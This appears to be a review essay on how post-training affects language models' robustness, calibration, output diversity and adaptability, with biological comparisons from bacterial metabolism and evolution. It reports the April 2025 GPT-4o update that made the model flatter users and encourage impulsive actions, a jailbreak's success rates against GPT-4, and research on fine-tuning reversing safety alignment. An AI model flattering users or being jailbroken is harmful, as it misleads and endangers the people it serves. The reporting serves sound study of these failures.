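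Part of Fast-Slow Training's advantage in this table comes from the prompt rather than the weights. In a separate run on CodeIO alone, the model scored 43.1% with the prompt it had trained with and 25.1% without it, compared with 38.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Its weights may drift less partly because they hold less of the new skill. This may not matter to a user who can always supply the prompt. The experiments with physics and mathematics are better evidence about the weights, because all the models learned HoVer-hard by the same method.

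The difference between the methods also depended on the tasks. When the order of the three tasks was reversed, ordinary reinforcement learning stalled on CodeIO again but did better than Fast-Slow Training on HoVer (49.0% versus 45.6%). With a 4-billion-weight model and a sequence of six easier puzzles, ordinary reinforcement learning learned all six. It trailed Fast-Slow Training by the most on a puzzle about counting animals' legs (80% versus 99.9%). Reinforcement learning can therefore make later learning much harder, but it does not always do so.

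### Returning towards pretraining behaviour

A model might also be hard to change lastingly because later training easily undoes what post-training added. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji et al.) calls this tendency elasticity and studies it in alignment training, which is post-training intended to make a model behave as its developers want.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model and saved versions of it along the way. They then trained an earlier version on the answers of a later one (forwards), and a later version on the answers of an earlier one (backwards). Training backwards gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models and three datasets. The loss for one pair of versions of Llama-2-7B was 0.159 backwards and 0.202 forwards, but some of the other differences were tiny. The two directions also used different target answers. The earlier versions'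 answers might have been easier to predict, in which case the lower loss would be little evidence of resistance to change.

Ji and colleagues tested how quickly opposite training undoes alignment. They trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or favourable film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models with more of the original training started with better scores, but their scores dropped faster and ended lower. The initial drop was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

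The explanation offered by Ji and colleagues compares datasets to springs joined end to end, with larger datasets as stiffer springs. If further training disturbs the model, the change in its fit to each dataset satisfies

size of dataset × change in fit ≈ constant

If the pretraining data are 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, the model's fit to the alignment data should change 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends this account to repeated fine-tuning and suggests that the training examples furthest from the aligned model's own predictions contribute most to reversing its alignment.

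The formula comes from a theorem about a model fitted to all the datasets together, but developers train on them one after another. It also fits poorly with the experiments by Riemer and colleagues described earlier, in which training on only 1,000 examples of a small task reduced a model's general abilities by 15 points.

The models may have become less safe or less favourable in tone because they learned from the unsafe answers or unfavourable reviews they had just trained on, rather than because they returned to pretraining behaviour. That would suggest high plasticity, at least in this direction. The change also required new training, so the models did not drift back on their own. Fast reversal is still a weakness for a developer, because a small amount of later fine-tuning can remove a behaviour that took much more data to add.

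### Learning from the prompt after fine-tuning

Some results described earlier suggest that fine-tuning can also make a model less able to adapt to its prompt. Sorensen and colleagues found that instruction tuning often made models worse at using examples that contradicted their expectations. In Chu and colleagues' navigation task, a model trained on compass directions almost always failed when the prompt told it to use left and right instead.

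Tiwari and colleagues provide some evidence about reinforcement learning, although their prompts contained instructions instead of worked examples. They optimised prompts for both the original model and a model already trained with reinforcement learning.

| Task | Weights | Ordinary prompt | Optimised prompt | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HoVer-hard | Original model | 2.6% | 10.1% | 7.5 |
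| HoVer-hard | After reinforcement learning | 16.4% | 19.3% | 2.9 |
| CodeIO | Original model | 22.8% | 30.2% | 7.4 |
| CodeIO | After reinforcement learning | 38.1% | 39.3% | 1.2 |

Better prompts helped much less after reinforcement learning. The model may have become less responsive to its prompt, or it may already have learned in training what the prompt would have supplied. Another result favours the second explanation. When Tiwari and colleagues optimised a prompt first and then ran reinforcement learning with that prompt fixed, the model scored 41.5% on CodeIO, compared with 41.4% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The prompt's initial advantage had disappeared, as one would expect if training eventually teaches the same things.

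Training a model with changing prompts seems to keep it more dependent on prompts. On HoVer-hard, a model trained with Fast-Slow Training scored 11.6% without an optimised prompt, 17.9% with a prompt written for the original model, and 21.2% with the prompt from its own training. The model therefore benefited from a prompt it had not trained with, but less than from a familiar one.

To separate a model's ability to learn from new examples from what it already knows, researchers could invent a rule that no earlier training could have taught, such as a new way of scoring a card game. They would give the base model and its fine-tuned versions 0, 4 or 16 worked examples and compare how much each one improved. A smaller improvement after fine-tuning would show a loss of adaptability, provided that all the versions could follow the answer format.

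### Telling the effects of control from those of long training

Fine-tuning is also extra training, so a loss of plasticity afterward could come from the attempt to control the model or just from the length of the training. The constant mixture of languages and the random-noise experiment show that long training can be harmful even when it isn't meant to control the model. The comparison between Fast-Slow Training and ordinary reinforcement learning comes closer to isolating the effect of the control method, because both models had trained for the same number of steps before they started on HoVer-hard.

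Training length is also unlikely to explain the failure after mathematics. Tiwari and colleagues trained on mathematics for at most 1,500 steps, with 512 attempts per step and at most 8,192 tokens per attempt, for a total of at most about 6 billion tokens. In the language-rotation experiment, even the smallest models trained on 40 billion tokens before they began to decline, and the formula predicts that a model with 8 billion weights would train on trillions of tokens first. The totals are not strictly comparable, because reinforcement learning changes a model differently from next-token prediction, but the difference is very large.

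The experiments on elasticity can't separate the effect of stronger control from the effect of more training, because a model trained on 10,000 examples of safe answers has received more of both than one trained on 1,000. The faster reversal in models with more pretraining might be another case of the fragility that Springer and colleagues found, since both research groups saw the effect in models with about 1 billion weights and 2 to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining.

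A cleaner experiment would start from one base model and train several copies for the same number of tokens. One copy would learn a narrow behaviour, such as always answering formally, while another would continue training on broad, pretraining-style text. The researchers would match how far the copies had moved from the base model, then teach each the same unfamiliar language from examples. Using examples avoids the problem of a model that never earns a reward. If the narrowly trained copy learned the language more slowly, the cause would be what it was trained to do, whereas if the copies learned equally fast, the loss of adaptability would come from training in general.

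## What released models show before and after post-training

Some developers publish both the base and post-trained versions of a language model, so anyone can compare them. But because the versions differ in many ways at once, a difference in their results rarely has a single clear cause.

### How well confidence matches accuracy

A model is well calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives a probability of 80%, about 80% are right. Calibration matters for robustness because a model that stays calibrated under new conditions becomes less confident when it becomes less accurate, which warns the user. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers by confidence and averages the gaps:

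ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a base model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 54 right, and gives the other 40 with 60% confidence and gets 24 right, so its ECE is zero. After post-training, it gives 80 answers with 95% confidence and gets 68 right, and gives the other 20 with 70% confidence and gets 12 right. It now gets 80 questions right instead of 78, but its confidence is 10 points too high in both groups, so its ECE is 0.10.

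In the best-known historical case, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported that GPT-4's base model and the version trained with RLHF did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites the same report as early evidence that post-training harms calibration, and tests six newer pairs of models on MMLU.

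| Model | Accuracy, base → post-trained | ECE, base → post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 63% → 69% | 0.07 → 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 74% → 79% | 0.06 → 0.11 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 68% → 73% | 0.04 → 0.24 |
| Qwen3, 30B | 81% → 83% | 0.04 → 0.14 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 49% → 58% | 0.06 → 0.42 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 73% → 74% | 0.10 → 0.25 |

After post-training, accuracy rose and calibration got worse in all six pairs, though calibration worsened less for the larger model in each family. Prompt format explains only a little of the decline in calibration. With the same plain prompts, the post-trained models' expected calibration error was on average 0.13 higher than the base models', and the usual chat format added another 0.03.

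Part of the overconfidence depends on whether the answer is attributed to the model or to the user. The post-trained models were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in an answer when the conversation presented it as their own than when it was presented as the user's. Presenting the model's answer as the user's therefore improved calibration without retraining.

Other measurements give conflicting results on whether post-training harms calibration. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that post-trained Qwen3 models were better calibrated than their base versions at every size, the opposite of what Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found in the same family. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested eight pairs of base and post-trained models on identifying what a user wants. Calibration was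 worse after post-training in five pairs and better in three. One of the three was Llama 3.1 8B, whose ECE fell from 0.40 to 0.33. The same base model had an ECE of only 0.07 on MMLU, so good calibration on exam questions does not always carry over to other tasks. The older finding still holds for several newer models, but the result depends on the task and probably on how researchers measure confidence.

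The training method may explain some of the variation. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three related versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version that had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning use a loss that is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each answer occurs in the data. DPO's loss lacks this property and does not discourage overconfidence. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found the worst calibration after DPO in a controlled comparison, and reduced the error with a fine-tuning method designed for calibration.

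Developers can also repair much of the damage to calibration after post-training by correcting the model's confidence. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) describes a method that uses a base model's confidence as a reference. The method reduced ECE from 0.21 to 0.07 for GPT-4o and from 0.25 to 0.05 for a Llama model trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

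### Variety of answers

The evidence that post-training makes answers less varied is more consistent. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the Llama 3.1 base models with Meta's post-trained versions and three others from the Tulu project. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the post-trained models chose 7 far too often, while the base models favoured it only slightly. In lists of ten numbers, the post-trained models tended to avoid repeats, although ten random draws from eleven numbers contain about three repeats on average.

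An opponent can exploit a predictable player. West and Potts had the models play two games against a program that could read the probability of each move and choose the best reply. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a model that plays rock 90% of the time loses 90% of its rounds to a program that always plays paper. In hide and seek, the model hid in one of seven places and the program searched one. The table shows the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

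| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71 |
| Base model, 70B | −15 | 51 |
| Tulu, supervised fine-tuning only | −21 | 6 |
| Tulu, all training stages | −34 | −34 |
| Meta's post-trained version | −50 | −38 |

The post-trained models were clearly less robust to this opponent, but few real opponents can read a model's probabilities. A model that can run a random number generator can also easily avoid the problem.

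West and Potts also ran a small poetry contest with human judges. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four subjects but never the most pleasant one, and a post-trained model wrote the judges' favourite poem on three of the four. Training models on what people say they prefer may therefore cause the loss of originality.

The pattern appears in other model families too. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that post-training substantially reduced the variety of characters, places, genres and other features in stories by Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with up to 72 billion weights. Larger post-trained models mostly wrote less varied stories than smaller ones.

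*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tested OLMo-3 checkpoints on 15 tasks to find out when variety in their answers disappears. It sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much they differed in meaning. The checkpoints included Think, which is trained to reason before answering, Instruct, which answers directly, and the RL-Zero versions, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

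| Version | Variety after supervised fine-tuning | Variety after DPO | Final variety | School mathematics, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | – | – | 100% | 56% |
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% | 93% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% | 80% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% | 50–61% |

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes, which users don't need. If a base model gives eight right answers and eight different wrong ones, correcting the wrong ones makes the set less varied. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety among correct answers separately. Its decline accounted for 83% of the total loss on an instruction-following test and about 60% in mathematics, but less than 10% on one of the programming tests.

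Post-training made the model reliably solve school mathematics problems that the base model could already solve in some attempts. Given 16 attempts, every version, including the base model, solved 94% to 97% of these problems at least once. Repeated attempts became less useful after post-training. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4. On a test built around common misconceptions, taking the most common answer made every model less accurate.

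### Unfamiliar tasks

There is less evidence about unfamiliar tasks, and it is mixed. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) used 94 tasks to test how accurate models are about the statistics of real populations. All the models did poorly. In every family, the post-trained version did at least as well overall as the base version, though some DeepSeek and Gemma 3 models got worse at individual tasks after post-training. This broadly agrees with OpenAI's earlier finding that RLHF made little difference to GPT-4's accuracy on exams.

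By contrast, Sorensen and colleagues' results, described earlier, showed that instruction tuning often made models worse at using new information in the prompt. The two results are compatible because a model may retain its knowledge after tuning, while new information in the prompt changes its predictions less.

A post-trained model's higher score may also partly reflect training on similar questions. Most developers do not publish their training data, so it is hard to tell whether a task is unfamiliar to a released model. OLMo-3's data are public, and Karouzos and colleagues found that 7% to 30% of the material in six of their 15 tests overlapped with its post-training data.

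### Changed behaviour and lost ability

In 2023, many users believed that GPT-4 was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the versions that OpenAI released in March and June of that year. Both were post-trained, so the comparison shows the effect of an update, not of post-training as a whole. In one test, the models had to say whether a number was prime. In another, they had to count the "happy" numbers in a short range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1.

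| Test of GPT-4 | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers, told to reason step by step | 84% | 51% |
| Prime numbers, not told to | 60% | 51% |
| Happy numbers, told to reason step by step | 84% | 35% |
| Happy numbers, not told to | 27% | 32% |
| Code passes its tests as written | 52% | 10% |
| Code passes after removal of surrounding text | 52% | 70% |

The code results are the clearest example of how a change in behaviour can look like a loss of ability. The June version put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running, but the code was correct more often than before. In the happy-number test, the June version did not follow the instruction to reason step by step and just gave an answer. When the prompt left out that instruction, it did slightly better than the March version.

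Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) criticised the first version of the paper in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* for not checking whether the code was correct and for testing only prime numbers. On such a test, a model that always answers "prime" scores 100% and one that always answers "not prime" scores 0%, though neither can tell primes from composites. When they tested 500 composites, the March version called nearly all of them prime and the June version called nearly all of them composite. They concluded that the model's default answer had changed but its ability had not.

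Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers, and the June version still did much worse than the March version, as the table shows. This result and Narayanan and Kapoor's can both be right because the two tests used different composite numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor left out any number with a factor below 30, which about 95% of the composite numbers in the range have. The March version probably recognised easy cases, such as even numbers, and guessed "prime" for the rest. If so, it had a limited skill that the June version did not use.

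One way to tell a change in behaviour from a loss of ability is to try to restore the old performance with a different prompt or several attempts. If that works, the ability was still there. Failure doesn't prove that the ability is gone, since a better prompt might still restore it. A change in behaviour alone can also do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an update can break software built on a model even if the model can still do everything it did before.

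The same update also made GPT-4 more robust in one respect. Chen and colleagues tried a well-known trick for getting models to answer questions they should refuse, and it worked on 78% of questions in March but 31% in June. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was very difficult to tell in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

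On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then widely used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and user feedback, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

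A small change in the balance of rewards can have this effect. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point less than an honest one on the main signal but 3 points more on user feedback. If the main signal has a weight of 80% and feedback 20%, the honest answer scores 0.2 points higher overall. If the weights change to 70% and 30%, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

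OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and decided to release the update. On 27 April it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the problem, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release.

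This case shows that training towards one goal can damage a behaviour that nobody is measuring. It is weaker evidence about robustness or adaptability, because OpenAI did not report that the model had lost any ability. OpenAI's explanation is plausible but untested, because the company restored the old model instead of retraining the new one and published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

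### Why released models and experiments can disagree

Developers pursue many aims at once in post-training. OpenAI, for example, rewards answers that are correct, helpful and safe, and that users like. If a model's output is less varied after post-training, the cause could be any of these aims, the examples it imitated or the extra training itself. The model usually becomes more useful at the same time, so comparing it before and after can't show whether the developer could have made it as useful without making its output less varied.

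Developers can also discard a version before release if it loses too much on their tests, so post-training can probably do more damage than published models show. The remaining losses are likely in qualities developers don't test or don't value, which may be why variety in outputs falls more consistently than exam scores.

This selection may explain the clearest conflict with the controlled experiments. Riemer and colleagues' models lost 15 points of general ability after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of a small task, while the six models in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' comparison gained about 5 points on MMLU. Developers also train on far more varied material, including more than two million examples for OLMo-3's supervised stage. Developers can therefore avoid large losses of general ability in practice, at least on the abilities they check.

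The results on variety mostly agree with the experiments. OLMo-3's RL-Zero versions kept 93% of the base model's variety, which fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward stays close to the original model. The Think version doesn't fit Kirk and colleagues' finding that variety is lower after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning. It lost 62% of the base model's variety during supervised fine-tuning and little more afterwards. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the data, because Think learned from the answers of only two other models. The Instruct version started its supervised training from the Think checkpoint but learned from more sources, and it recovered some of the variety.

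## What biology shows about control, robustness and adaptability

Biologists studying what organisms lose by specialising can grow many copies of one organism, change one condition at a time and follow the descendants for decades. People who compare released models cannot run such experiments. But an organism has no developer, so anyone comparing it with a tuned network has to specify what acts as the controller, what it controls and which disturbance follows.

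### Fast growth and slow switching

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* grows well on glucose, which it breaks down through a chain of reactions called glycolysis, excreting acetate as waste. When the glucose runs out, it can live on the acetate, but only by running much of the chain backwards. Growth almost stops while the cell changes over, a delay biologists call the lag.

Basan, Honda and colleagues (2020), in *A universal trade-off between growth and lag in fluctuating environments*, moved growing cultures abruptly from one food to another. They measured the lag as the time lost compared with an instant switch. Some lags lasted 10 hours, although the bacteria doubled in under two hours on either food. The faster a culture had been growing, the longer its lag, roughly according to

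lag = α / (λc − λ)

Here λ is the growth rate before the switch, λc is a critical rate of about 1.1 per hour, and α depends on the new food. For acetate, α is about 0.78, so a culture growing at 0.5 per hour loses 1.3 hours, one growing at 0.9 loses 3.9 hours and one at 1.0 loses 7.8 hours. Basan and colleagues confirmed the trade-off in another bacterium, *Bacillus subtilis*, and in baker's yeast.

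Comparing one strain on several foods leaves it unclear whether the food or the growth rate explains the difference in adaptability, because both change together. Mutations provide better evidence. *Universal Trade-off*, a Harvard Medical School news article about the study, mentions that some simple mutations let *E. coli* grow much faster in particular conditions but make it worse at adapting.

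Schink, Christodoulou and colleagues worked out why the cell takes so long to adapt from glucose to acetate in *Glycolysis/gluconeogenesis specialization in microbes is driven by biochemical constraints of flux sensing* (2022). At two points in the chain of reactions, the forward and backward reactions need different enzymes. If both enzymes are active, they undo each other's work and waste fuel. When a cell grows on glucose, the substance at one end of the chain is plentiful and the one at the other end is scarce, and this difference keeps the backward enzymes switched off. After a switch to acetate, both substances nearly disappear, so the difference no longer sets the direction, and the leftover forward enzymes cancel almost everything the backward ones achieve.

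Chemistry doesn't determine which direction a bacterium favors. *E. coli* takes about 5 hours to resume growth after a switch from glucose to acetate, but resumes almost at once after the reverse switch. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which grows fastest on foods such as malate, has the opposite pattern. A relative, *Pseudomonas putida*, takes one to two hours in either direction, but grows about 20% more slowly on malate than *P. aeruginosa* does. When Schink and colleagues ran their model with random settings, none of the settings combined quick switching in both directions with little wasted fuel.

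They also described how a cell could avoid this limit by detecting each food directly and shutting down the wrong enzymes immediately. Such a cell would need far more regulation and would suffer whenever it shut enzymes down by mistake. The limit therefore applies to one common way of regulating metabolism, and might not apply to others.

Whether slow switching matters depends on how often conditions change. In an invented case, strain A grows at 1.0 per hour after a 5-hour lag, and strain B grows at 0.7 per hour after a 1-hour lag. If the food changes every T hours, the logarithm of each strain's growth per period is

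A: 1.0 × (T − 5)  B: 0.7 × (T − 1)

The two are equal when T is 14.3 hours. With a change every 10 hours, A multiplies 148-fold per period and B 545-fold. With a change every 24 hours, A multiplies 18 times as much as B per period. *Evolutionary learning of microbial populations in partially predictable environments* (Dal Bello and Grilli, 2025) models how evolution resolves this trade-off when the changes are partly predictable. A population can also contain both types, which *Phenotypic heterogeneity in lag reflects an evolutionarily stable bet-hedging strategy* (2025) treats as a form of insurance.

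Many wild yeasts hardly pause in their growth when they switch from glucose to galactose, another sugar, because they start making the enzymes for galactose hours before the glucose runs out. Making these enzymes early slows their growth while glucose remains. *Shaping of microbial phenotypes by trade-offs* (Zhu and Dai, 2024) reviews this trade-off and several others like it.

In all these cases, the controller is the cell's own regulation of its enzyme mix, and the disturbance is a change of food. The closest result in a network comes from Chu and colleagues' navigation model, which was trained on compass directions and then failed when prompted for left and right directions. But the causes differ, because a cell has a limited supply of protein and needs hours to replace it, whereas a network doesn't have to dismantle one skill before using another. If a model still has both skills, a new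 prompt can switch it from one to the other immediately.

### Thirty years on one sugar

The lag concerns what a single cell can do within hours. The best evidence on whether a whole lineage loses abilities when it specialises comes from an experiment that Richard Lenski started in 1988. In it, twelve populations of *E. coli* live on glucose, and every day researchers move 1% of each population to fresh liquid. The researchers exert control by choosing the food, and the disturbance is a test on a different food.

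Such a lineage could lose its other abilities in two ways. Mutations that help on glucose may do harm in other environments, which is a trade-off. Or genes that the bacteria no longer need may decay, because natural selection does not remove mutations that damage them. Decay should be much worse in "mutator" populations, whose faulty DNA repair can raise the mutation rate about a hundredfold.

In 2000, Vaughn Cooper and Lenski reported results that favoured a trade-off. They used a dye to measure how actively the cells respired on 95 foods. Over the first 20,000 generations, many populations lost function on the same foods, and the mutators were not significantly worse than the rest. Leiby and Marx (2014) measured growth directly and got a different answer, reported in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*. The table counts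 every pairing of a strain with a food on which the original bacteria could grow.

| Strains | Grew faster than the ancestor | Grew more slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Normal mutation rate, 20,000 generations | 118 | 58 |
| Mutators, 20,000 generations | 47 | 41 |
| Normal mutation rate, 50,000 generations | 80 | 52 |
| Mutators, 50,000 generations | 39 | 115 |

After 20,000 generations on glucose alone, the bacteria had improved on other foods more often than they had worsened. Large losses came later, almost entirely in the mutators, the populations with high mutation rates. The mutators also did better relative to their ancestor at 30 °C than at 37 °C, the temperature at which they had evolved, as expected if thousands of small mutations had made their proteins less stable.

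The dye test gave misleading results because the evolved bacteria had become worse at changing the dye's colour in general. Their scores fell even on glucose, where their competitive fitness had risen by about 70%. The older result therefore shows the risk of measuring ability indirectly, much like the benchmark answers that had the right content in the wrong format.

Cooper (2014), in *The Origins of Specialization*, accepted most of this but still saw trade-offs in some of the early losses. He also noted that by 20,000 generations every population grew less well above 40 °C and below 20 °C. The conclusion therefore depends on whether one measures breadth across foods or across temperatures. *Antagonistic pleiotropy for carbon use is rare in new mutations* (2018) also found few trade-offs, at least for foods, although it counted any change in growth of less than 5% as no change.

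Neglect should do little damage to a fine-tuned network, apart from the effect of weight decay, which shrinks every weight. Mutations hit unused genes at random, whereas a training step does not change a weight that has no effect on the loss. This is why b₂ kept its correct value in the three-weight example of feature distortion. Forgetting must therefore come mostly from weights that the old and new tasks share, which is closer to the explanation that Leiby and Marx found inadequate for bacteria. The remedy still looks similar to the one for neglect, since replaying old material during training restores the pressure that the glucose experiment removed.

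### When robustness helps a lineage to change

Members of a species usually turn out much alike despite genetic differences and different surroundings. The biologist C. H. Waddington called this canalization. Development leads to the same result from many starting points, as a valley leads water to the same river. He expected the same processes to protect an organism against mutations, changes in its surroundings and random variation. *Genes Confer Similar Robustness to Environmental, Stochastic, and Genetic Perturbations in Yeast* (2010) supports this with data on yeast strains that each lacked one gene. Inactivating a gene tended to affect all three kinds of robustness together.

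Biologists disagree about whether this buffering evolved for a purpose. *Mutational robustness and the role of buffer genes in evolvability* (2024) sets out the view that it is a by-product. In a typical protein network, most proteins have few partners, so losing one of these proteins changes little.

Whatever its origin, such protection looks like an obstacle to evolution, because natural selection acts on differences between organisms and mutations produce few differences in robust ones. This is the biological version of the worry that control reduces adaptability. Development is the controller, and it holds the organism's traits steady against disturbances such as mutation.

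A robust system can still adapt because selection cannot remove mutations that have no effect, so they accumulate. *Nonlinear Dynamics in Gene Regulation Promote Robustness and Evolvability of Gene Expression* describes the result as a network of different genotypes that all produce the same trait. A population can spread across this network, and different parts of the network are one mutation away from different new traits.

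A hypothetical example shows when robustness gives a population access to more new traits. Suppose every genotype has 100 possible mutations. In a fragile species, 90 of them change the trait, so the population stays at one genotype and can reach 90 new traits. In a robust species, only 10 of them change the trait, but the population has spread over 50 genotypes. If each genotype leads to a different set of 10 traits, the population can reach 500. If all 50 lead to the same 10, it can reach only those 10, which is fewer than the fragile species can.

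In 2008, Andreas Wagner distinguished robust genotypes from robust traits. Mutations to a robust genotype produce fewer new traits, but when many connected genotypes produce the same trait, the population as a whole can reach more new ones. In 2010, Jeremy Draghi and colleagues used a mathematical model to show that robustness can speed up or slow down adaptation, depending on population size, mutation rate and the share of possible traits each genotype can reach.

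Some experiments suggest that robustness can help adaptation. McBride, Ogbunugafor and Turner (2008) found that virus populations founded from robust clones evolved greater resistance to heat shock than those founded from fragile clones (*Robustness promotes evolvability of thermotolerance in an RNA virus*). Elena and Sanjuán (2008) found that robustness helped self-replicating programs adapt in the long term, at least in simple environments (*The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms*). These results are enough to refute the claim that robustness always blocks change, but they cover only one trait in one virus and a set of simulations, so they don't show how often robustness helps.

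This mechanism has no clear counterpart in an ordinary trained network, because it needs a population. A model is a single set of weights, and training moves it in a calculated direction instead of selecting among random variants. Springer and colleagues found that long pretraining reduced both small models' robustness to random weight changes and their performance after fine-tuning. A loss of hidden variation can't explain this, because the models had none to lose. The error-correcting basins in language models resemble canalization more closely, but they protect activations rather than weights and may have no effect on later training.

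Another result from biology may apply better to learned systems. Frank (2007), in *Maladaptation and the Paradox of Robustness in Evolution*, modelled an organism with one trait that does a job and another that compensates when the first fails. Better compensation weakens selection on the first trait, which often evolves to use fewer resources and work less well. Something similar could happen to a model trained with a correction in place, because errors that the correction hides do not affect the loss. Fast-Slow Training, by Tiwari and colleagues, may be an example. With its optimised prompt, their model predicted program output better than a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but without the prompt it did much worse than that model.

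### Why sugar metabolism oscillates

Glycolysis also needs control from moment to moment. It uses some of the cell's fuel molecule, ATP, in its early steps and makes more in its later ones. *Biological Oscillators in Nanonetworks* describes the main regulator, an early enzyme inhibited by ATP and activated by ADP, the spent form of ATP. This enzyme is the controller, the rate of glycolysis is what it controls, and a change in the cell's demand for ATP is the disturbance.

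This control does not always bring the substances in the chain to steady levels. Researchers have seen them rise and fall rhythmically in yeast since the 1960s, even under constant conditions, and later in heart and pancreatic cells (*The return of metabolism*, 2025).

Fiona Chandra, Gentian Buzi and John Doyle argued in 2011 that the oscillations are a side effect of an unavoidable trade-off between robustness and efficiency. The cell must spend fuel before it can make any, so its corrections arrive late, and strong late corrections overshoot. Their proof belongs to the same family as Bode's integral. A much simpler invented model shows the conflict. Let x be the amount of ATP above or below normal, d an extra demand at every step, and g the strength of a correction that responds to the level one step earlier:

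x(t+1) = x(t) − g·x(t−1) − d

| Strength g | Average shortfall in the long run | Behaviour after demand rises |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4d | settles smoothly |
| 0.5 | 2d | swings, then settles |
| 1 | d | swings forever |

Strengthening the control halves the shortfall, and strengthening it further halves it again, but this takes the system to the edge of instability. According to Chandra, Buzi and Doyle, a cell can ease this conflict by making more of the enzymes for the later steps, but this makes the cell less efficient because it uses more protein.

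The observed oscillations fit this theory, but they also fit other explanations, because many systems with strong, delayed feedback oscillate. For instance, *Dynamic fluctuations in a bacterial metabolic network* (2023) predicts them in *E. coli* from an ordinary simulation with four substances and six reactions. The mathematical result supports the theory more strongly, and it applies to systems that must consume their own product to make more of it.

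A language model does not do this, and a fixed steering vector involves no feedback that could overshoot. The comparison applies only to methods that measure and correct. Herbster and colleagues' selective methods correct the same activation they measure, so there is no delay. A method that scored each finished paragraph and then adjusted the steering strength would act late, and if it corrected too strongly, the text might swing between too formal and too casual.

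### Genes that people add to cells

Synthetic biologists steer cells towards behaviours they choose, whereas nobody steered the organisms described so far, except in the loose sense that Lenski chose the food. These biologists insert genes that make a bacterium produce a drug, for example, or glow when it meets a pollutant. A set of such genes that regulate one another is called a gene circuit. The cell did not evolve with the circuit in place, just as a pretrained network did not train with a steering vector in place.

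A circuit uses energy and protein-making machinery that the cell would otherwise use for growth. Biologists call this the circuit's burden. Eventually a mutation breaks the circuit in one cell, whose descendants grow faster than their neighbours and take over the culture. Here the disturbance comes from inside the controlled system. The glucose experiment shows a similar loss without genetic engineering: all twelve populations lost the ability to use the sugar ribose early on.

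The speed of the takeover follows from simple arithmetic. If intact cells complete s fewer doublings per hour than broken ones, and no further circuits break, half the culture is broken after

time = log₂(intact cells per broken cell at the start) / s

| Burden s (doublings lost per hour) | Broken cells at the start | Hours until half are broken |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 in a million | 66 |
| 0.1 | 1 in a million | 199 |
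| 0.1 | 1 in 100 million | 266 |
| 0.02 | 1 in a million | 997 |

In these invented cases, starting with a hundred times fewer broken cells makes the circuit last a third longer, while cutting its burden on the cell to a fifth makes it last five times as long. Reducing the burden is therefore usually more effective. Another design links the circuit to an essential gene, so a mutation that breaks the circuit also stops the cell from growing.

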